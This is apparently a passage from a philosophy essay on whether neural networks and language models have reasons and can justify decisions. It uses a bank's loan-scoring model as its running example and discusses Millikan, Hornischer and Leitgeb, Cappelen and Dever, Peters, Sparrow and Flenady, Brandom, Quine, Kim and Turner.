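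Millikan usually decides what a signal is about by looking at what uses it. A frog snaps at small dark things, but its stomach needs food, so she thinks the signal is about food. Karen Neander, another defender of functions, thinks it is about something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can pick out. In the network, later layers use the postcode feature, and during training they did well when the output matched an officer's decision. Millikan's method therefore suggests that the feature is about people whom officers would refuse, and that the researchers' label, "postcode", describes only how the network identifies them. A bank that accepted this would have to say that its model responds to its officers' habits, which is a poor reason to give the applicant.

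Researchers can learn more here than biologists can, because they can rerun a network's training with a change. They might retrain the model on data in which the minority is spread evenly over all postcodes, and find that the feature's weight settles at 0.2 instead of 0.9. That would be good evidence that ethnicity explains most of the penalty, which a regulator would want to know. It wouldn't show that detecting ethnicity is the feature's function, because the weight also depended on the postcode being printed on the form. Both facts were needed, just as north and oxygen were both needed in the case of the bacteria.

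A naturalist could accept that the feature has several functions, or that it is vague which one it has. Many natural facts are vague, and this wouldn't make functions unreal. But the bank has to tell the newcomer whether the model malfunctioned when it penalised him, and on this view there may be no single answer.

### Neurons as reasons of a measurable strength

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, use a theory that doesn't refer to how a network came about. They treat a neuron as a reason and calculate how strongly it "speaks for" or against a proposition. They base the calculation on Leitgeb's axiomatic theory, in which reasons act like forces and add up, so one reason may support several propositions and several reasons may support one. His axioms fix everything except a constant that sets the unit.

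The researchers begin by choosing a set of situations in which someone could use the network, such as images paired with the correct labels. They record how active the neuron is in each situation. They treat a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of images labelled 3. Then they take some initial probabilities $b$ for the situations, multiply each by $e$ to the power of the neuron's activation there, and rescale so that the total is 1. If $x_w$ is the activation in situation $w$, the new probability of a proposition $A$ is

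$$b'(A) = \frac{\sum_{w \in A} e^{x_w}\, b(w)}{\sum_{w} e^{x_w}\, b(w)}$$

The strength with which the neuron supports $A$ is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds on $A$ have changed:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{b'(A)\,/\,b'(\text{not } A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not } A)}\right)$$

Suppose there are four equally likely situations, the neuron's activations in them are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and $A$ is true in the first two. Weighting each situation by the exponential of its activation gives the two where $A$ is true a combined weight of $e^2 + e^1 \approx 10.11$, and the other two $1 + 1 = 2$. The odds on $A$ rise from even to about 5.05 to 1, and its probability from 50% to about 83%. The strength is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(5.05)$, or about 0.81. A negative strength would mean the neuron counts against $A$.

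The activations of several neurons add up, but their strengths generally don't. A second neuron with the same activations would bring the totals to 4, 2, 0 and 0 and the strength of the pair to about 1.72, a little more than twice the single neuron's 0.81. Strength also depends on the initial probabilities. If the four situations had probabilities of 10%, 40%, 25% and 25%, the odds on $A$ would still start even, but the strength of the single neuron would be about 0.65.

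Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They sampled 1,024 images from outside the training data and calculated how strongly each neuron supports each digit. Strengths were fairly low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. In the last layer, each digit's own output neuron strongly supported that digit, and the other nine counted strongly against it.

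To test whether the figures describe how the network works, they altered neurons in a late layer containing 128 of them. For images of a given digit, they changed the activations of the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit. The network stopped recognising the digit in 100% of cases, for every digit except 1. They then tried the harder task of making the network see a chosen digit in images of other digits, by changing the 20 neurons that most strongly supported it. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. Changing the network's answer at random would produce the chosen digit about one time in nine, so the strengths do seem to pick out neurons that matter for particular digits. The first result is weaker evidence, because the researchers report no comparison with 20 neurons chosen at random, and a large enough disturbance to any 20 might also stop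 the network recognising the digit.

They had similar success with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they asked to classify film reviews. Changing ten neurons in the last layer, the five that most strongly supported one verdict and the five that counted most strongly against it, turned 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers into "negative". The reverse change worked in 98.6% of cases. These tasks are simple, and Hornischer and Leitgeb say larger models and harder tasks have yet to be tried.

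They also trained networks to have better reasons, by adding a penalty to the loss when an output neuron gives only weak support to its own digit. A digit network trained this way was no more accurate on ordinary images, but it was more accurate on images that the researchers had altered to mislead it. With a moderate amount of misleading noise, it classified 78.6% of them correctly, against 69.9% for a copy trained without the penalty. With more noise, the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%.

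### Being evidence and being treated as a reason

All these figures concern evidence. When a neuron supports "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 0.81, its activity gives anyone who knows how the neuron behaves evidence that the image shows a 3, just as a thermometer's reading gives evidence of the temperature. The probabilities $b$ in the formula are meant to be somebody's beliefs, but in the experiments the researchers chose them, giving every situation the same probability. So the strength measures how far someone with those beliefs would revise them if she took the neuron's activations as her reason. It doesn't follow that the network holds or revises any such beliefs.

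The neuron differs from a thermometer in that the rest of the network uses what the neuron indicates. The experiments with altered neurons support this, and Dretske's theory explains how it came about. If training connected the neuron to the output "3" because it indicated 3s, then the network responds to the neuron's activity *because* that activity is evidence of a 3. This is perhaps the best case for saying that a network treats something as a reason. The case is much weaker when missed payments affect a score only by making the form longer.

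Even so, calling the feature a "reason" in the loan case doesn't specify what it is a reason for. Suppose that the four situations are old applications, and that the postcode feature had activations of 2, 1, 0 and 0 in them. The bank's officers refused the first two applicants. Later, the second and third defaulted on loans from other lenders, and the first and fourth repaid theirs. The feature supports "an officer refused this person" with a strength of 0.81, as before. For "this person defaulted", the weights are $e^1 + 1 \approx 3.72$ for default and $e^2 + 1 \approx 8.39$ for repayment, which gives a strength of about −0.41. The feature is therefore evidence both that an officer would refuse someone and that the person would repay.

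The network adds the same 0.9 to the score whichever proposition we choose. If it treats the postcode as a reason at all, we can describe it as concluding that an officer would have refused, and then its evidence is good. But the bank needs a reason to refuse the loan, and the officers' past decisions are relevant to that only if the officers were right. Hornischer and Leitgeb face a similar choice when they train networks to predict people's incomes from Alabama census data. They add a penalty when the output supports a prediction of high income more strongly for one sex than for the other. For the lower of their two income thresholds, this made the strength of support more equal between the sexes without reducing accuracy. The researchers themselves imposed the requirement that sex shouldn't affect the strength of a reason.

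People who treat something as a reason also usually stop relying on it when they learn of an undercutting defeater, as the dyer's assistant does under the orange street lamp. The test doesn't show that either network gave its neurons less weight because the noise had made them unreliable. A simpler explanation for why one network coped better with misleading noise is that its neurons remained better evidence, since the penalty had trained them to give strong support.

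One could train a network to do that as well, much as the engineer added a second sensor to the dyer's colour meter. A naturalist might say that treating something as a reason means having enough adjustments of this kind, each of which training produced because it helped. A normativist will object that every adjustment inherits the standard set by the labels, so a network trained on the officers' decisions would learn to ignore the postcode in exactly the cases where the officers had. The objection is correct about this network. But people's habits of reasoning also began with what their parents and teachers rewarded, and some people later decided that their teachers had been wrong.

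## Whether a system can answer for its decisions as people do

When people come to doubt what their teachers rewarded, it is often because someone asked for their reasons. If Owen, who handles the bank's complaints, asks Martin to justify refusing a customer, he wants to hear about her payments and income, not about Martin's brain, which Martin couldn't tell him much about anyway. If Martin can justify a decision without knowing anything about his neurons, it isn't obvious why anyone should look for a justification among the neurons of the bank's model.

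### The comparison with the brain

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) discusses a case much like the applicant's. A bank turns down Lucie's mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank shows her a diagram of the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and explains that programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. The bank then lets her watch her data pass through the layers. Lucie points to a neuron whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number has no meaning by itself. She asks whether the trouble was her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, and the bank can't tell her.

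Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason. They point out that people have always been able to justify their decisions without knowing the internal structure of their brains, so such knowledge can't be necessary. They are also strongly tempted to conclude that it is irrelevant. If it is, they say, studying a network's computational structure "will never lead to the space of reasons".

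Such knowledge seems clearly unnecessary, which supports the claim that a mechanistic account is never itself a justification. A complete map of Martin's brain wouldn't show that he was right to refuse the customer, and it's hard to see why a map of the model would show that its decision was right.

Facts about brains can still matter, just as DNA matters to whether a conviction is sound even though courts convicted people on good evidence for centuries before anyone could test it. Suppose Martin has had a small stroke, and a neurologist finds that he no longer notices the left side of a page, where the bank's form shows the applicant's income. Her finding doesn't settle whether any particular refusal was right, but it undercuts the bank's reason for trusting his refusals, so the bank ought to look at them again.

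Martin can also tell people what he considered, so they rarely need to examine his brain. SmartCredit produces only a number, so someone who wants to know what its score of 550 was based on has to experiment with the inputs or look inside the network.

Cappelen and Dever have another argument for looking elsewhere. Reasons have content, meaning they are about something, and they hold that the content of a system's outputs depends on things outside the system, such as its causal history. They think the same is true of people, so that nobody could find out what a chemist means by "copper" just by examining her neurons. If they are right, a researcher can't learn from an attribution graph alone that pattern 4417 stands for missed payments. She can still find out by combining the graph with facts about the applications that activate the pattern, which is roughly how researchers already label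 features.

One of Cappelen and Dever's own arguments gives us a reason to study a network's mechanism, though they were tempted to call knowledge of it irrelevant. They consider a rival view on which a network's outputs have no content and are only evidence, as a thermometer's reading is. They object that we don't know what such a network responds to. A network that picks out photographs of stop signs may be responding to some complicated property that happened to go with stop signs in the training photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs may respond to different properties, and a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Cappelen and Dever seem too pessimistic here, because testing the network on new photographs gives us some reason to trust it. But we could learn more directly which property it responds to from an accurate account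 of its mechanism.

The comparison with the brain also counts against the common opposing argument that a neural network can't have reasons because it only multiplies numbers. Martin's neurons only exchange chemical and electrical signals, and no single neuron understands what a missed payment is. If having a mechanism ruled out having reasons, Martin wouldn't have any. This doesn't show that the bank's model has reasons, since kidneys, which have no reasons, also have mechanisms. But anyone who thinks that Martin can have reasons and the model can't must find some other difference between them.

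### Explaining machines by beliefs and aims

If we explain what people do without mentioning their neurons, perhaps we should explain machines the same way. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people can meet. They argue that justifying an action belongs to practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, and that people do this by citing things like their beliefs and aims. They think we should justify algorithms' decisions in the same form, and they prefer such explanations to descriptions of a tool's "architectural innards".

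They take this form of explanation from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, but this would take far too long. She could more quickly use a description of what its parts are designed to do. Or she could assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and work out the best move. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. He applies it to anything whose behaviour it predicts usefully and in detail, and has used it for clams and thermostats as well as people.

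Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people can take in a very simple statistical model all at once, and can at least inspect a large collection of decision trees piece by piece. He thinks they can do neither with a deep neural network or a human being. To help us assess whether a decision is justified, he argues, an explanation in many cases needs only to track the system's behaviour and have something like the structure of an explanation by beliefs and desires.

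An explanation like this would give the applicant something to dispute. The bank might tell her that its model believes people who have missed two payments are likely to default, and that it aims to avoid defaults. She could then deny that she missed the payments, or argue that they are poor evidence that she will default. She couldn't do much with the statement that pattern 4417 added 1.8. But beliefs and aims are still only motivating reasons. Othello had those too, and they didn't justify what he did. Zerilli reasonably claims that such an explanation helps us *assess* a decision, but whoever assesses it still has to ask whether the belief is true and the aim acceptable.

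It is less clear that tracking the system's behaviour is enough. The model might screen 1,000 applicants and refuse all 240 who have missed two or more payments, along with 60 people from one postcode who have never missed any. The explanation "It refuses people who have missed two or more payments" predicts 940 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, but it is wrong about all 60 people from that postcode, who have the strongest complaint. Zerilli accepts that some decisions call for deeper explanations, but we can't identify those decisions from an explanation that works well on average.

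### Reasons that people try to live up to

The case for treating people and machines alike also relies on evidence that people don't know why they do things. In one experiment, Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some of them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some philosophers infer that human decisions are as opaque as those of neural networks.

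Uwe Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people who state a reason usually commit themselves to acting in ways that fit it, as well as describing what has already happened in their minds. Other people criticise them if they don't act that way. For example, a recruiter might say that she rejected a candidate for lack of relevant experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, people will accuse her of inconsistency, rather than just conclude that experience sometimes matters to her and sometimes doesn't.

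Later, similar studies support him. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had explained a choice they hadn't made went on choosing that face. In another study, researchers asked people to rate a statement about policy, then misled some of them about which view they had supported. Many adopted the view they thought they had expressed. The change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it. A reason someone made up on the spot can therefore become a cause of what they do next.

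Peters contrasts this with the common practice of using a separate program to explain a neural network. One such program, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. It may then report that a diagnosis of flu depended on the patient's sneezing and headache. But LIME has no influence on the network it describes. In his example, a network predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and the prisoners' ages and ethnicities are correlated. The explaining program may report that the network used a prisoner's age when it actually used his ethnicity. That report will stay false until a programmer changes something, whereas a judge who said she was going by age might try to do so in future.

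Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines. As evidence that most people's accounts of their reasons are fairly reliable, he says that we seldom hear them accused of inconsistency. This evidence is weak because we rarely see enough of another person's decisions to compare them (a customer of Martin's sees only one).

Less reassuringly, the people in the experiments stayed faithful to reasons that had played no part in their original choices. If Martin refuses a customer because of her neighbourhood, tells her it was because of her missed payments, and then applies a strict rule about missed payments to everyone else, he has become more predictable. But Peters grants that nobody can change the past cause of a decision, so her explanation is still false. Consistency doesn't make the rule a good one either, but the next customer can find out what the rule is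 and challenge it.

He also argues that habits people can't explain may still rest on reasons. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis even though she has forgotten the arguments that first taught her to make it. He contrasts her with a network that finds correlations in data largely by itself, though he admits that experts pick up prejudices as well as good habits. The contrast is less sharp for the bank's model, because it learned from officers' decisions, and some of those officers presumably had good reasons. The model's habits may therefore come from reasons, as the doctor's do, although nobody explained those reasons to the model.

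### Whether a language model's stated reasons constrain it

Peters's argument applies to networks with a separate explaining program. A language model can state reasons for its own outputs, and because each new word depends partly on the words before it, those reasons can affect what it says later in the same conversation. But its weights stay the same, so unless someone puts the stated reasons into the prompt, the model will assess the next applicant as though it had never given them.

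Researchers can test whether a stated reason constrains a model even within one conversation. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) does so on a very small scale. Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its short answer as a set of commitments. He then pushed the model to restate its position in more morally loaded terms, and told it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. Its replies stayed coherent, and it could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons, and that the models are not yet unambiguous participants in it.

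This is one answer from one model, and deciding whether a withdrawal was clear enough takes some interpretation. But it fits the evidence that models' written steps sometimes have little effect on their answers. A bank could run a more direct test by asking its model how it treats payments missed more than three years ago. Suppose the model replies that it ignores them. The bank would then give it 100 applications from people whose only fault is an old missed payment, once after that reply and once without it. If the model refuses 40 of them without the reply and 2 after it, the stated reason constrains its decisions. If it refuses 39 after the reply, the stated reason has little effect on them.

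A good result wouldn't show that the model regulates itself as people do. The recruiter sticks to her reason partly because she would be embarrassed to be caught ignoring it, and partly because she thinks she ought to. The model might stick to its reason because its training rewarded consistent text. Why the model sticks to its reason may matter less to the applicant than whether it does, since she mainly needs to know that the bank judges others by the standard it applied to her.

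### Whether machines can make claims

Following Brandom, we could say that the model lacks something more basic than consistency, because it can't undertake commitments at all. Some philosophers who apply his work to AI therefore regard today's systems as complicated tools. A doctor who says that a patient has a fever may cite her thermometer, but she is the one making the claim. On this view, people talk as though an AI system had made a claim only because it is so complex. If the system is too complex for the doctor to understand or check, she may be unable to give reasons for a diagnosis that depends on it, and so can't properly take responsibility for the diagnosis.

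Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines' apparent assertions give us, in themselves, no reason to believe or do anything. Asserting something is an act, and on Brandom's account whoever asserts it is responsible for defending it. Most people who have considered the question agree that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. If so, machines can't assert anything either, and their apparent assertions can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

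Sparrow and Flenady have their own explanation of why machines can't be responsible. They argue that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine her feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. On their view, we have no idea what would count as remorse in something that looks like a filing cabinet. They know many philosophers will reject this explanation, but their main argument needs only the conclusion that machines can't be responsible, which is widely shared.

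They illustrate their view with Brandom's parrot. When the parrot squawks "That is red", we can use only the fact that it squawked as a premise. If a person says it, we can also use *what she said* as a premise, and ask her to defend it if someone disputes it. An officer who relies on the bank's model is like someone listening to the parrot. She can observe that the model's refusals match later defaults and come to believe that an applicant is a bad risk, but she is responsible for that belief. If she answers a challenge with "The machine said so", she is only excusing herself, like McDowell's drugged believer who can't help what he believes. To justify her belief, she has to say why she relies on the machine.

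This doesn't always require her to know how it works. Sparrow and Flenady allow that it may be enough for someone whose judgement her peers respect to have watched the machine over time and found it reliable. They therefore reject the view that nobody can answer for an opaque tool. But they also think that more than reliability needs defending. If police officers use a program's predictions to arrest people from a minority they have long over-policed, the public can ask what the arrests are for, and an expert's assurance that the program is accurate doesn't answer that. Permission to rely on a machine can also be withdrawn if it turns out to have been a mistake, just as later judges may overturn a ruling.

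Sparrow and Flenady's claim that outputs are worthless as evidence unless someone vouches for them seems too strong. Suppose a hiker finds an old rain gauge in a field, and nobody answers for it because its owner died years ago. If she checks it against a ruler and a jug of water, its reading is evidence of how much rain has fallen. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she has now vouched for it herself. That is fair, but her check showed that the gauge was already giving evidence before anyone accepted responsibility for it. She does lack someone else to blame if the reading is wrong.

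Their step from moral responsibility to responsibility for claims is also questionable. They use Brandom's example of someone who thinks of himself as a good chess player. He has that status only if players he recognises as good also recognise him. If they stop, he loses the status, although nobody has accused him of a moral wrong and he has nothing to feel remorse for. People might treat a language model similarly, accepting its claims on some subjects and withdrawing its entitlement to make them when it makes mistakes. Sparrow and Flenady would probably answer that people can deserve blame for careless claims as well as careless acts, as when a doctor commits malpractice. That is true of doctors, but it doesn't show that only something that can deserve blame can make a claim.

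### Who counts as a player

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" (2026) argues that large language models (LLMs) don't understand language, because they don't take part in the practices that give language its meaning. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, supports and extends this argument. The original article relies on Brandom's point that conforming to a regularity isn't the same as following a norm. Language models learn which words tend to follow which others. Developers often train them further on people's judgements of their answers, but according to Sambrotta this only adjusts the statistics. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model doesn't understand the reward it receives in such training as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it.

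Brandom's argument about regularities, like Kripke's about "plus" and "quus", was about people. If a record of regularities shows no norms in a model, the same kind of record shows none in Martin. So a model's statistical training can't be what distinguishes it from him.

Sambrotta has a better argument, based on how people teach children. Parents who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. On this account the difference lies partly in how others treat the learner, which raises the question of whether it would be right to treat a model the same way. Treating a system as committed seems pointless unless it can keep to what it has said, defend it, and withdraw it when it should, so tests like Muhammad's would be relevant. Sambrotta insists that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system understands. But parents have only a child's behaviour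 and the knowledge that other children who behaved this way grew up to give reasons. We have no such background knowledge about machines, which is a good reason for caution but not for thinking that no evidence could ever count.

If models don't assert anything, we need another description of what they do, and Sambrotta suggests "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but involve no commitments. He rejects the idea that chatbots assert things on someone else's behalf, because in ordinary conversations no identifiable person or organisation stands behind what a chatbot says. In the applicant's case, however, the bank chose the model and sends her the decision, so we can reasonably treat the refusal as the bank's own act, as we would if a clerk had sent it.

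In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Leonardo Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to reach a more permissive conclusion, that a system built on deep neural networks may be a rational agent however complex those networks are. He argues that a system is in the space of reasons if it can give reasons and ask for them as players of Brandom's game do. He seems right about complexity, since Martin's brain is no easier to follow than the bank's model. Most followers of Brandom could also accept his condition, because they disagree mainly about what playing the game involves. Some systems may already be close to playing it if that takes only appropriate moves, such as citing evidence and dropping refuted claims, but they may be no closer than the parrot if players must have something at stake when a claim fails.

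*A Categorical Analysis* sets an even stricter requirement, holding that commitments presuppose consciousness. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness that animals have, from sapience, the ability to use concepts and give reasons. Many people think sapience requires sentience, but Sambrotta notes that some recent work denies this, citing Simonelli's 2026 paper "Sapience without sentience". Sambrotta himself thinks accountability to others matters more here than sentience.

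Brandom's discussion of AI in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) doesn't rule out machines in advance. He takes the central claim of AI to be that an algorithm could build the abilities needed to use a vocabulary out of simpler abilities that creatures without language already have. Perini-Santos and Barth argue in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom* that this idea from classical AI, in which programmers write rules for a machine to follow, is fundamental to Brandom's project.

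They think the project runs into the "frame problem", the difficulty of knowing which of one's beliefs a new fact affects. When an officer learns that an applicant has changed jobs, he sees at once that this may affect her income but doesn't affect whether she missed a payment last year. He doesn't check all his beliefs one by one, and it is very hard to write rules that tell a machine which ones to skip. Brandom answers that some abilities come from training, not from an algorithm that combines simpler abilities. As Perini-Santos and Barth say, this brings him close to machine learning, though they doubt that it fits the framework of his 2008 book.

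They also see a parallel between *Making It Explicit* and the attempt to explain AI systems. Researchers could use explainable AI to state the inferences behind decisions that affect the public, much as people use "if" and "then" to state the ones they already make. A researcher who discovers that the bank's model adds 0.9 for a certain postcode can state this as "If someone lives there, count it against her". Perhaps nobody at the bank has said this, but the bank has been acting on it, and people can now ask whether it is entitled to. Using a circuit this way is more modest than treating it as a justification, and it doesn't depend on whether the model has any commitments.

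### Who must answer the applicant

Sparrow and Flenady hold that a person has to answer the applicant, telling her which facts count against her and, if he relied on the model, why he was entitled to. If he cites its record, she can ask how often it was right about borrowers whose payments the bank itself had failed to collect. But naming somebody isn't enough, because the bank might print Martin's name on every letter while giving him thirty seconds for each application and no means of checking the model's output. Sparrow and Flenady warn that we may end up unjustly holding people responsible for claims they couldn't stand behind. The bank would then be wronging Martin as well as the applicant.

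Zerilli and colleagues would be satisfied if the bank told Lucie what the model took to be true of her and what it was aiming at, much as a manager might explain an absent colleague's decision. Given the example of the sixty people from one postcode, she should also want to know how well the explanation fits applicants like her. Cappelen and Dever think she is entitled to a justifying reason, but they admit that their theory gives her no procedure for getting one from SmartCredit. For now, someone at the bank would have to supply it.

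If Peters is right, a refused applicant should also want her answer from someone who will be bound by it. When an officer tells her the bank refused her because of two missed payments, she can hold him to that reason if she learns that a neighbour with the same record got a loan. A bank could achieve something similar without relying on anyone's conscience by recording the reason it gives for each refusal and having staff check later decisions against it. Peters says his argument concerns a single person and a single machine, not combinations of the two, so he needn't object to this.

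Marchettoni's view allows that the model could answer the loan applicant itself. She might tell it that the bank's own system failed to collect her payments, and it might agree that the missed payments shouldn't count against her. If the model can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, she has won the argument but still doesn't have the loan. The same could happen with a human clerk who admits a mistake that his manager refuses to correct. So the bank owes her an answer even if the model is a participant in that game.

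She would also gain something if the model isn't a participant in the game of reasons. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), language models produce candidate moves in that game, and people decide what standing those moves have. The model's reply would then be a suggestion that her objection is sound. An officer who reads it has to check the collection records, and then either approve the loan or tell her what else counts against it.

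## Naturalists who reject the division

An officer who answers the applicant has to tell her both what led the bank to refuse and why the missed payments justified refusing. Goldman and Millikan try to explain justification by facts about reliability or natural selection, so they have to show how norms arise from causes. Other naturalists deny that this task exists, though they disagree about why.

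### Settling for psychology

W. V. Quine reached this position by studying a failed project, the empiricists' attempt to base our knowledge of physical things on sensory experience. In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), Quine divides the project into two parts. The first was to prove statements about physical things from statements about experience. Hume had already despaired of that, because even a modest generalisation, such as that sugar dissolves in tea, covers more cases than anyone has observed. The second was to translate statements about physical things into statements about experience, which wouldn't prove them but would show exactly what they claim. Rudolf Carnap came nearest to doing this, in a 1928 book.

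Quine thinks translation fails because a single statement usually predicts no experience by itself. "There is sugar in this tea" leads me to expect a sweet taste only if I also assume that my tongue is working and that nobody has added salt. If the tea doesn't taste sweet, I can give up either assumption instead of the statement about sugar. Only larger bodies of theory have consequences for experience, so we can't translate them sentence by sentence.

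After both failures, Quine sees little point in inventing ways people might have built their picture of the world from what their senses supply, when we could find out how they actually build it. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asks. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, would become a chapter of psychology that studies how patterns of light at the eye lead a person to describe a three-dimensional world. Philosophers used to think it circular to use science to explain how we know science. Quine replies that the circularity matters only to someone who still hopes to deduce science from observation.

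Quine is ready to replace a good deal of traditional epistemology. For example, philosophers had disputed whether observation starts with the flat pattern of light on the retina or with the solid objects we are aware of seeing, because they wanted to know which comes first in justifying our beliefs. Quine says that whichever is causally nearer to the sense organs comes first, but he would rather talk about causal nearness and drop the question of priority.

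Tracing a model's steps from input to output with an attribution graph is much like the study Quine recommends for people. He could agree that the graph doesn't justify the refusal, and add that we should stop expecting anything to justify it in the way traditional epistemologists wanted.

In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"* (1988), Jaegwon Kim argues that this gives up too much. He agrees that nobody can deduce science from experience, but deduction from foundations that are certain was only Descartes's answer to the question of what we ought to believe. Other answers allow evidence to make a conclusion probable without proving it, and the failure of Descartes's answer doesn't count against them. Kim adds that if there could be no theory of justification, a disappointed epistemologist would have no more reason to take up psychology than hydrodynamics or ornithology.

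Quine answers that psychology also studies how evidence relates to theory. Kim replies that it studies a different relation. The causal route from stimulation to belief varies from one species to another, but how well some evidence supports a theory doesn't depend on who is thinking about it. The same point applies to networks. One bank's model may add 1.8 to the margin for two missed payments while another's adds 0.6, but the payments aren't three times better evidence of default at the first bank.

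Kim concludes that if epistemologists stop studying justification, they also stop studying knowledge, because knowledge requires justification. He adds that they could no longer study belief either. We can find out what someone believes only by interpreting what she says and does, which requires assuming that her beliefs largely make sense together and judging how well they support one another. A psychologist might try to avoid such judgements by studying only neural states, but she still has to interpret the person if she identifies those states by the beliefs that go with them. If she leaves beliefs out, it is unclear what her work has to do with knowledge.

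This last argument has less force against circuit researchers. They must interpret pattern 4417 before they can tell the applicant anything useful, but deciding that a pattern tracks missed payments takes much less judgement about rationality than deciding what a person believes. Kim's argument about evidence applies to them fully. It is also compatible with much of naturalism. He holds that whether a belief is justified always depends on natural facts about it, and he thinks Goldman, who tries to say which facts these are, is closer to Descartes than to Quine.

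Quine later denied that he had abandoned norms. In *Pursuit of Truth* he says that normative epistemology becomes a chapter of engineering, "the technology of anticipating sensory stimulation". For instance, the scientific finding that information about the world reaches us only through our senses gives us reason to distrust telepaths and soothsayers. Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, quotes him as adding that the normative "becomes descriptive" once we state the goal. An engineer who says that a bridge ought to have deeper foundations means that it will otherwise collapse in a flood. In the same way, a statistician can tell the bank to ignore refusals that depend on the typeface of the form if it wants to forecast defaults accurately.

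This is a good reply to anyone who thinks science can never yield an "ought". But Wrenn distinguishes seven versions of the complaint that Quine leaves out norms, and finds that the appeal to engineering answers only the four simplest. The others concern goals. It may be true that people who want to get the most out of dinner should eat with friends, and that people who want to get the most out of heroin should take it with friends. Only the first goal is worth having, and we don't seem able to learn from engineering which goals are worth having for their own sake.

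So Quine can find a use for the graph, since an engineer could study it to improve the model's forecasts. An engineer who only wants accurate forecasts will keep the postcode if it improves them. But the applicant objected that lenders shouldn't consider postcodes, not that doing so makes their forecasts worse.

### Explaining norms without normative facts

In *Explaining the Normative* (2010), Stephen Turner argues against philosophers who think that there are normative facts in addition to causal ones. According to his short summary, *The Argument of Explaining the Normative*, these philosophers use "normativity" to explain things such as correctness, rationality and social institutions, which sociologists and anthropologists have already explained without it.

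If islanders never fish in a certain lagoon because, they say, it is taboo, an anthropologist can explain their behaviour by what they believe, how they teach their children and what they do to offenders. Adding that the lagoon really is taboo would explain nothing more. Turner thinks the same holds for our own talk of obligation and correctness. Gaitán-Torres (2013), in *Normativity for Social Sciences*, quotes Turner's discussion of "Good Bad Theories", which aren't scientifically true but help the people who accept them to understand one another and coordinate what they do.

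In the dispute over Martin's refusal, Owen says that Martin had no right to conclude that the customer won't repay. A sociologist can explain why Owen says this by citing his training, the complaints he has handled and the reactions he expects from colleagues. If the bank apologises to the customer, she can explain that too. She could use a definition that Turner quotes in *The Tacit and the Explicit*, a reply to critics, where a norm is a propensity to feel shame and expect sanctions at the thought of behaving in a forbidden way. If she can explain everything that anyone at the bank thought, felt and did, the fact that Martin wasn't entitled to his claim seems to explain nothing more.

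Turner also offers an explanation of why philosophers believe in such facts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Normativity and Naturalism in the Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, he thinks they first describe something in a way that emphasises its normative side, such as the correctness of an action. They then show that the obvious causal explanations don't account for the correctness, and infer that only an irreducible norm could. The reviewer agrees with Turner that the redescription is dubious. If we report that Owen *correctly* objected, no account of his training will explain the word "correctly", but we could have reported only that he objected.

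This is a serious criticism of anyone who cites norms to explain what people do. It doesn't affect the argument about circuits, whose only claim is that justifying a decision means showing that it has a certain standing. A normativist who accepts that argument can let sociologists explain everything that happens at the bank. She may even find their success unsurprising. In *Social Science and 'Normative Facts'*, Noguera (2013) expects the same of most social scientists, who he thinks would regard Turner's main thesis as trivially true.

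Normativists can also reply that Turner's argument undermines itself. He offers considerations meant to support his conclusion. A sociologist might explain why some readers accept it, perhaps because they trained in sociology, but their training is no reason for anyone else to agree. If claiming that one thing supports another is like claiming that the lagoon is taboo, then Turner's considerations don't support his conclusion. The conclusion might still be true, but he would have given nobody a reason to believe it.

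Turner addresses a version of this answer, on which social science itself depends on norms of rationality. According to the publisher's description of his book, he replies that we understand other people's reasoning through empathy, which needs no "parallel normative world". Empathy may well explain how we follow someone's reasoning, but we can follow bad reasoning too. After five reds in a row at roulette, a gambler bets on black because he feels that black is due. Anyone who has had the same feeling can understand him, but he is still mistaken. Turner needs his readers not only to follow his argument but also to see that it is better than the gambler's.

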